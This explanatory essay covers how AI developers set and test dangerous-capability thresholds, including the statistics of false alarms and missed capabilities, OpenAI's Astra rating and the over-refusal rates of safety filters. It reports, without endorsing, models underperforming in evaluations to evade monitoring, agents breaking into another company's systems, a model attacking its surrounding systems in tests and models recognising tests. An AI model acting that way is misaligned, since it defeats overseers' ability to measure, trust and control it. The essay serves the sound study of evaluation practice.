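| Test close to the real task | 60% | 1% | 9% | 94% |

A model's failure on the easy rule-out test is very reassuring here, but only if anything that can do the hard task can also do the easy one. That is a safer assumption about people than about AI models. If uneven abilities give a dangerous model a 20% chance of failing the easy test, the risk that remains after a failure is about ten times as high. Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught. The *Preparedness Framework* tells evaluators who face this problem to find a method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

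Once a rule-out test is saturated, a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. Evaluators then need a harder test or other evidence.

### The companies' thresholds compared

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing it.

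Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 for known ones and CB-2 for novel ones), and another concerns the speed of AI research. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the new version has no threshold for cyber operations, which he finds odd because OpenAI and Google both treat the area as central. He guesses that the models would have passed every test.

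Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The table uses the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or completes the work without people | CB-1: known weapons. CB-2: replaces scarce expertise for novel weapons | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
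| Cyber security | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | High: worth a strong mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Progress at twice its speed before AI began to accelerate it | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of a research team |

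A doubling in the speed of research would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well below OpenAI's fivefold measure for Critical. Anthropic's threshold makes more sense as an early warning, because once progress is five times as fast, a year's worth of it takes about ten weeks.

The companies also handle the margin before a threshold differently. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its early-warning tests at scores it expects a model to reach before the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber security in 2025. DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level but that a revised version might reach it within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. OpenAI's framework has no numerical margin, but it promises to begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it treats the result of any single round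 of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also state beforehand which risks they would find unacceptable, and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, gains after testing and safeguards that work less well than expected.

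In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. It has risk tiers for cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier.

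### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic was the first to add safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters against help with weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people who used the model to help plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. This score is too high to dismiss, but it measures written plans and does not prove that a novice could carry one out.

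OpenAI followed within two months. In June it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer, as having reached that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof, so the safeguards came on unless evaluators could show that a model was not dangerous. This made sense for biology because the safeguards left most of the product usable, and a missed capability could have led to many deaths. OpenAI did the same in cyber security in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in that area.

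### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, the same question came up at the Critical level, where the framework commits OpenAI to a much more drastic response. OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised OpenAI for not yet working out what those safeguards would be.

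On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a rating. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

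On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described how this had affected its work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the work it covered. Not all of this was due to the rating, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. The 2025 version had said this revision would come before any model reached Critical.

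OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the evidence included Astra's results on ExploitBench and on the newer version of it, where Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer version has 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to execute commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

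These results are strong, but they don't quite meet the definition of Critical, which requires working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, so its experts had to infer that the model could also attack other systems. That inference is reasonable because browsers are among the most heavily defended software in common use, and waiting for a demonstration on many critical systems would have meant attacking them.

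The earlier, weaker finding had already prompted most of the response. By the time of the formal rating, OpenAI had strengthened its controls and, on 28 August, restarted the large training run. It declared Astra Critical and ready for release in the same announcement, so the instruction to halt development had no practical effect. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. If OpenAI had waited until September to act, it would have spent 25 more days developing and using the model under weaker controls.

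OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two newer models and has separate sets of biological tests for the High and Critical levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models are rated Critical in cyber security and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High in AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

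The biological results were harder to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not confident, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. When a model gets worse in one domain after improving in others, evaluators have good reason to repeat the tests with fine-tuning.

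### When judgement replaces the tests

Anthropic had clear rule-out tests for AI research until its models began to pass them. According to The Next Web, the company's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic has therefore had to rely more on the opinions of its staff. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

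In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. None thought it could. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to 17% of all staff could have thought otherwise, by the rule used earlier for failed attempts. Staff also have a stake in the answer, and it is unclear what each of them meant by an entry-level researcher.

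That May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, question framing and coarse answers. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a 2025 trial, for instance, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's most important objection was to the argument itself, because AI could speed up research a great deal long before it replaced any researcher. Evidence against full replacement is therefore only weak evidence against acceleration.

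Some of these criticisms required unpublished information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared, including the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with participants and some results of its internal monitoring. When a company bases a safety decision on a survey, it should at least publish the questions, the number of people asked and any answers that changed afterwards.

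### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

Anthropic has also moved towards measuring acceleration directly. SiliconANGLE reports that the August Risk Report sets the threshold at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster. It judged that the pace had not yet doubled, but was less confident of this than before.

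Later estimates were closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. The Claude Haiku 5.5 card later reported 1.7 times, and METR estimated 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the study and the policy, then said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold.

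METR's figure doesn't settle whether there was a doubling. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic therefore can't claim to have ruled out a doubling, nor can Cotra claim that METR has demonstrated one, so the answer depends on who has the burden of proof.

Whether the threshold is met also depends on what has to double. If only AI's share of the acceleration counts, which METR guessed at about 80%, the speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. A different baseline could put it above. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when some researchers already used AI. If AI had sped up progress by 10% in that period, the speed-up over the "pre-AI" rate would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1.

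Anthropic's published case that it has not crossed the threshold is its August judgement that the pace had not doubled. That judgement came before METR's study and already carried a warning about confidence. In 2025, Anthropic treated being unable to rule out a biology capability as enough reason to bring in safeguards. By that standard, it should now act as though it has crossed the threshold. Cotra's stronger claim that Anthropic has crossed it goes somewhat beyond the evidence METR could publish.

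Crossing a threshold has less definite consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument that its work is safe, but Mowshowitz objects that the company itself decides whether the argument is strong. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, though The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not asked for one.

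### How often to retest

A threshold works only if evaluators test often enough to notice a model crossing it. Suppose that an ability doubles every d months, evaluators test every T months, and safeguards take S months to build. To have the safeguards ready in time, the alarm has to go off at

alarm level = feared level × 2^(−(T + S)/d).

If evaluators are worried about a model that can complete 40-hour attacks, and T and S are both three months, they should set the alarm at about 14 hours if the ability doubles every four months, or at five hours if it doubles every two. The battery also has to give precise results at the alarm level, or evaluators can't rely on the margin.

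This calculation assumes smooth growth. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation, and no formula for the margin can remove that limitation. If an ability goes from nothing to full strength between two tests, no intermediate score will set off an alarm. More frequent tests can only shorten the time before someone notices.

Companies once tied those tests to scale. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective computation counts better methods as well as more computing. Anthropic used a fourfold increase. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8% to 80% over a thirteenfold increase in size, so tests at sixfold steps would have given one reading in between.

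Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic dropped these checkpoints in its 2026 policy. The company instead promises a Risk Report every three to six months, plus an update when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of learning that an internal model warrants one. He considers three to six months slow when new models arrive about every two months. An ability that doubles every four months would grow 1.7 times in three months and 2.8 times in six.

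Tests at release would also miss models that are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one, and that it did not plan to release the model. Anthropic's researchers could use it, so the risks from accelerated research and unauthorised actions were already present.

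Checkpoints based only on computation leave a long gap at the end of a training run. If a run lasts 90 days at a steady pace and evaluators test after each doubling of computation, their last two tests come on days 45 and 90. A sudden ability could go unnoticed for more than six weeks. Running small tests every week would cut that to seven days, and evaluators could keep the larger tests for checkpoints where a score on the small tests changes.

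Evaluators also need to retest an unchanged model when its surroundings change. OpenAI's framework requires this when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, releases its weights or adds significant features. The framework also covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but evaluators can find those only by testing updates they expect to be minor. The EU code is more practical because it calls for light, mostly automated tests at trigger points that a company sets in advance, based on factors such as time, computation, stage of development or the number of people with access.

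### Capability as a proxy for risk

Critics of these frameworks argue that a capability threshold measures the wrong thing, because harm also depends on who can use a model, whether the safeguards work and what the model tends to do. For example, suppose 20 groups a year try to misuse a model, 5% of those who get its full help would succeed, and safeguards stop nine groups in ten. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If the safeguards stop no one, the expected number rises to one a year, although the model's capability is the same.

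Safeguards sometimes fail without anyone noticing, in ways that no capability test could find. According to the blog post on the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters that had lasted eleven months. The Next Web's headline gives a figure of 133 million contractor chats without filters against biological weapons.

A model's tendencies can matter as much as its abilities. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the company's most serious incidents, none of its models had reached Critical, its highest threshold. In a similar situation that OpenAI later built as a test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the trials, while the more capable Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI has since added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in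 other settings, and that Astra's ability to recognise tests limits what the result shows.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power, and use that to set their capability thresholds. They did not recommend relying mainly on risk estimates for individual decisions, because these are still too unreliable. In the example above, nobody knows whether two groups would try or 20, and that alone changes the estimate tenfold. Two teams can at least repeat a capability test and compare their results.

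Anthropic's new policy moves further from fixed thresholds. It calls for a complete argument that the risk is low, covering the model's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. Such an argument can take account of a failed filter or a worrying tendency, which a capability score cannot, but it is also much easier to slant. An outsider can check whether a model scored above 80%, but needs the company's evidence, and often its cooperation, to check a 186-page argument.

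OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, each could loosen its requirements a little after the others did, and the least careful developer would end up setting the standard for all of them.

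## Weighing false alarms against missed capabilities

Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, however carefully a developer sets its thresholds. They raise a false alarm when they flag a model that lacks a dangerous ability, and they miss when they clear a model that has it. Lowering the threshold for flagging a model reduces misses but increases false alarms. The right threshold therefore depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, and on how common dangerous models are.

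### Who pays for each mistake

A false alarm delays a release, and the developer loses revenue while competitors catch up. The extra safeguards also block users' legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocks requests about pathogens and toxins would hinder similar research today, and patients might wait longer for treatment.

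Unpopular restrictions can also make people less willing to accept later ones. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports sharp criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", made the limits visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the limits.

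The harm from a missed capability falls mostly on people outside the developer, who may never have used the model. How much harm it does also depends on how the developer released the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can add filters when it discovers its mistake. If it has published the weights, people will have copies that it cannot recall, and they can remove any safeguards it built in.

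### When to raise a flag

Suppose that a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, each compared with the right decision, and that p is the probability that the model has the ability. Flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a capability is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, evaluators should flag a concern whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 1/101, or about 1%.

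The threshold depends on what the developer will do about the flag. In this made-up example, a miss always costs 1,000 units:

| Response to a flag | Cost if it was unnecessary | Flag above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor use more closely | 1 | 0.1% |
| Filter dangerous topics | 10 | 1% |
| Halt development | 200 | 17% |

A company can therefore reasonably turn on filters at a probability that would not justify stopping a training run.

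M includes only harm that the response would prevent. If filters stop half the attacks, or if attackers can get the same help from another company's model half the time, M is half as large and the 1% threshold becomes 2%.

A developer can also choose the wrong threshold if it considers only its own losses. Suppose a miss does society 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a twentieth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, the ratio is 5, so it would wait until the probability reached 17%. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio, or at least to see it.

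### Why most flags will be wrong

Suppose 2% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. Of 1,000 models, 20 have the ability, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

That sounds like a poor test, but it's much better than having none. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs 100, the totals are:

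| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag no models | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Flag every model | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Follow the test | 98 | 2 | 298 |

A flag raises the probability from 2% to 16%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%. The 1% threshold lies between these two values, so the decision depends on the test result.

Repeated false alarms may lead managers to stop listening, even when evaluators follow the best available policy. If each flag has a 16% chance of being right, there is a 43% chance that the first five are all wrong. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating the probability with each flag, so that nobody takes "we can't rule this out" to mean "this model is dangerous".

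The same arithmetic applies to the filters that a developer adds after evaluators flag a capability. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter blocks 99% of such requests and 1% of the rest. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it blocked.

### Running forty tests at once

A large battery gives chance more opportunities. If evaluators run 40 independent tests on a model that has not changed, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

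1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

On average, two of the tests would give a false alarm. Real tests often overlap, which makes it less likely that at least one will give a false alarm. But when one does, several others may too, and evaluators could mistake this for confirmation.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has to meet a level of 0.125%. The chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%, but evaluators miss more real changes. In the earlier example, 370 items per model gave an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6%. With the correction, that chance would fall to about one in three, and evaluators would need about 790 items per model to restore it to 80%.

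The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the average share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. For each test, evaluators calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. They sort the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/40, the second with 2 × 0.05/40, and so on. They then flag every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011 and 0.003, and the others are all above 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg flags three results and Bonferroni flags two.

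Neither method accounts for the harm a missed capability could cause. A strict correction makes sense before a company announces that a model has improved at poetry, but in biology it could hide the only early sign of a dangerous ability. In biology tests, evaluators do better to investigate every result flagged before correction and save the strict standard for the final decision.

### A cheap screen before an expensive test

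Evaluators can test models in two stages. Doctors often do this with patients, starting with a cheap test that misses few cases and then giving a more accurate, expensive one to people who test positive. Suppose a set of automated questions flags 95% of the models that have a given ability and 20% of those that don't. Experts then test only the flagged models, with a method that flags 95% of those with the ability and 2% of those without it.

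Of the 1,000 models, 215 go on to the second test, which flags 22, 18 of them correctly. The share of correct flags rises from 16% to 82% with no more misses than before, and the experts test 215 models instead of 1,000.

The developer still has to decide what to do while the experts work. A model flagged by the screen has about a 9% chance of having the ability, far above the 1% threshold, so temporary safeguards are justified. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5% and the developer can remove the safeguards.

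These figures assume the two tests make different mistakes. If a model refuses dangerous requests in both, or the same broken tool spoils both, the second test cannot correct the first.

Retesting on new items also reduces false alarms in a large battery. If 40 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, counting only results that repeat on the retest lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 87% to about 10%.

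### What a clean result is worth

To clear a model, evaluators rely mainly on clean results, in which it never does the dangerous thing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, calculates how many clean trials a decision requires. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model produces harmful output at a rate r and that it does so at half that rate. Each clean trial makes the higher rate a little less likely, and after n of them its odds have been multiplied by

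[(1 − r) / (1 − r/2)]ⁿ.

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the odds of the higher rate have to fall to 1 in 100 before release is the better choice. This is the earlier rule written in odds. The last column below repeats Kaur's calculation for someone who starts with a 2% suspicion instead of even odds:

| Rate of harmful output | Clean trials needed from even odds | Clean trials needed from 2% |
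| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 915 | 142 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | about 1,430 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | about 14,300 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is enough to rule out a fairly common kind of harmful output, but far too few to rule out the rarer kinds if the evaluator starts from even odds that the model produces them. If a model gave harmful outputs to 0.1% of prompts, a typical suite of 520 prompts would still elicit none 59% of the time.

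The trials also have to be independent, but test writers often produce many versions of one prompt. If the prompts come in groups of 25 versions and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, evaluators would need about 3,100 prompts to get as much information as from 915 independent ones.

Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence much faster. In Kaur's made-up example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If evaluators start out thinking a model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, three failed campaigns would be enough to clear it. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers try, because they choose each prompt based on the last. Evaluators can estimate the 90% success rate only by running the campaign on models known to have the ability, such as password-locked models. Kaur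 says that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

The preprint has one author, who describes the mathematics as elementary, and its calculations concern rates of harmful output. They count a refusal as a clean trial, which is reasonable for measuring how a released model behaves but not what it can do. For a capability test, evaluators should exclude refusals and compare a model that succeeds at some rate s with one that can't do the task at all. After n failures, the odds that the model has the ability are multiplied by (1 − s)ⁿ. Starting from even odds and with the same cost ratio, it takes 459 failures to clear the model if s is 1%, but only 13 if the concern is a model that completes a cyber range in three runs out of ten.

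However, no number of failed trials can make up for poor elicitation. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the evaluators' methods would never bring out the ability in a model that has it. Failed trials can then lower the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of ten at most, so an evaluator who starts at even odds will never get below a probability of 9%. Near that limit, money is better spent on fine-tuning or a better harness than on more trials.

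### A biology trial with 153 novices

Soon after Anthropic took its precautions with Claude Opus 4, a trial in the summer of 2025 came close to testing whether such models could help novices make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the steps of building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models, including the Opus 4 series without its filters, and 76 to use the internet alone.

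The participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

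Other measures favoured the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

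The trial was too small for such low success rates. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A trial like this would therefore find no significant effect 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they made no difference. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

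That is far from enough to refute the precautions of 2025, which make sense at a probability of 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial doesn't confirm them either, because nobody showed that models helped people complete the whole sequence. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial is better evidence that written tests overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

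### Finding out whether a flag was right

If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the model may have lacked the ability, or nobody may have tried. A year without an attack is just as hard to interpret when evaluators decided not to flag the model. Evaluators therefore have to retest the model with better methods.

Companies have little reason to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards are on. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic writes that it may spend less time on this question if the relevant protections are already in place. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model can help with known biological and chemical weapons. Later it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence, and that the test results support the view that the model "may" have crossed the threshold.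 All three statements lead to the same safeguards, but only the first would count as confirming a flag.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because evaluators usually follow up only the models they flagged. In the example of 1,000 models and a single test, 884 models receive no flag, and two of those have the ability. Expert tests on a random 100 of the 884 would probably find neither. A better way to estimate the miss rate is to slip models with known hidden abilities into the ordinary testing process and count how many go unflagged.

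Even a correct decision can go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the surrounding software. They recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption fails. Evaluators could do the same for a cleared model, for example by ending the clearance whenever someone builds a harness that raises the model's scores.

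### Harmless requests that safeguards block

Anthropic's system cards report how often models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The card for Fable 5.1 compares several models in seven languages, both through the programming interface that developers use and on the claude.ai website, where a set of standing instructions guides the model:

| Model | Harmless requests refused: interface | Harmful requests helped: interface | Harmless requests refused: website | Harmful requests helped: website |
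| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 5.3% | 0.34% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 3.7% | 0.47% | 1.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 3.3% | 1.54% | 0.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 3.1% | 0.59% | 0.5% |

The website's instructions made Fable 5.1 refuse one more harmless request in 300 and cut the share of harmful requests it helped with by nine tenths. Fewer misses don't always mean more false alarms. On the website, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 5 and also helped with fewer harmful ones. But in tests of cyber requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 while refusing malicious ones much more reliably, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5.

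These low rates exclude most of the blocking that users notice, because Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the separate filters it uses on released models. When it released Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the company as saying that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks and doesn't show which users were affected. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the filter blocked every one, the average would be 3%, but biologists could not use the model for their work.

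Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and announced in August that the filter was now triggered about 85% less often on biology. Most ordinary questions about health and schoolwork should get through, but the filter still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, and expects that model to block more harmless work than Opus 5 does.

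Anthropic charges users for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has answered. On a support page, it says that it does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards harder, and that biology is among the categories where false positives are rarest.

### The case for precaution and the case against it

The case for precaution starts from the fact that a company can undo some mistakes but not others. Anthropic loosened its biology filter within about two months of release, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. The company also argues that waiting for a precise filter, instead of using a broad one, would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

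Critics can reply that nobody has measured how much worse a missed capability is than a false alarm, so a company can choose a ratio large enough to justify anything. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, evaluators should flag a concern above a probability of 0.01%. If they begin with a 2% suspicion and see a one in ten chance that their elicitation would miss the capability, even endless clean results would only lower the probability to 0.2%. The safeguards would stay on regardless of the test results, which is a serious problem for a rule meant to follow the evidence. Developers can partly address this by publishing the ratio before testing, along with the result that would lead them to remove the safeguards.

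The argument against precaution is that it does certain harm for a speculative benefit. Most flags are wrong, and blocked researchers lose work. No public trial has shown that models let novices complete the laboratory work for a virus, and people who want help can turn to a less careful company.

A policy can be right even when most of its alarms are false. In the example of 1,000 models, following the test instead of flagging nothing adds 98 units of loss from false alarms but avoids 1,800 from misses. The point about other companies is valid only if their models are equally capable and easier to misuse. In that case, M is smaller and the threshold should rise.

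On the evidence so far, narrow filters on a model that the developer still controls are the easiest precaution to defend. A halt in development is harder to defend because it would do far more harm if the alarm were false. Publishing a model's weights calls for the most caution because the developer cannot correct for a missed capability afterwards.

Anthropic's 85% reduction supports both sides, since the original filter's drawbacks were partly temporary and much of its blocking was avoidable. Anthropic says that the new filter will "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not include a comparison of how many such requests get past the new and old filters. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better filter and how much from accepting more misses.
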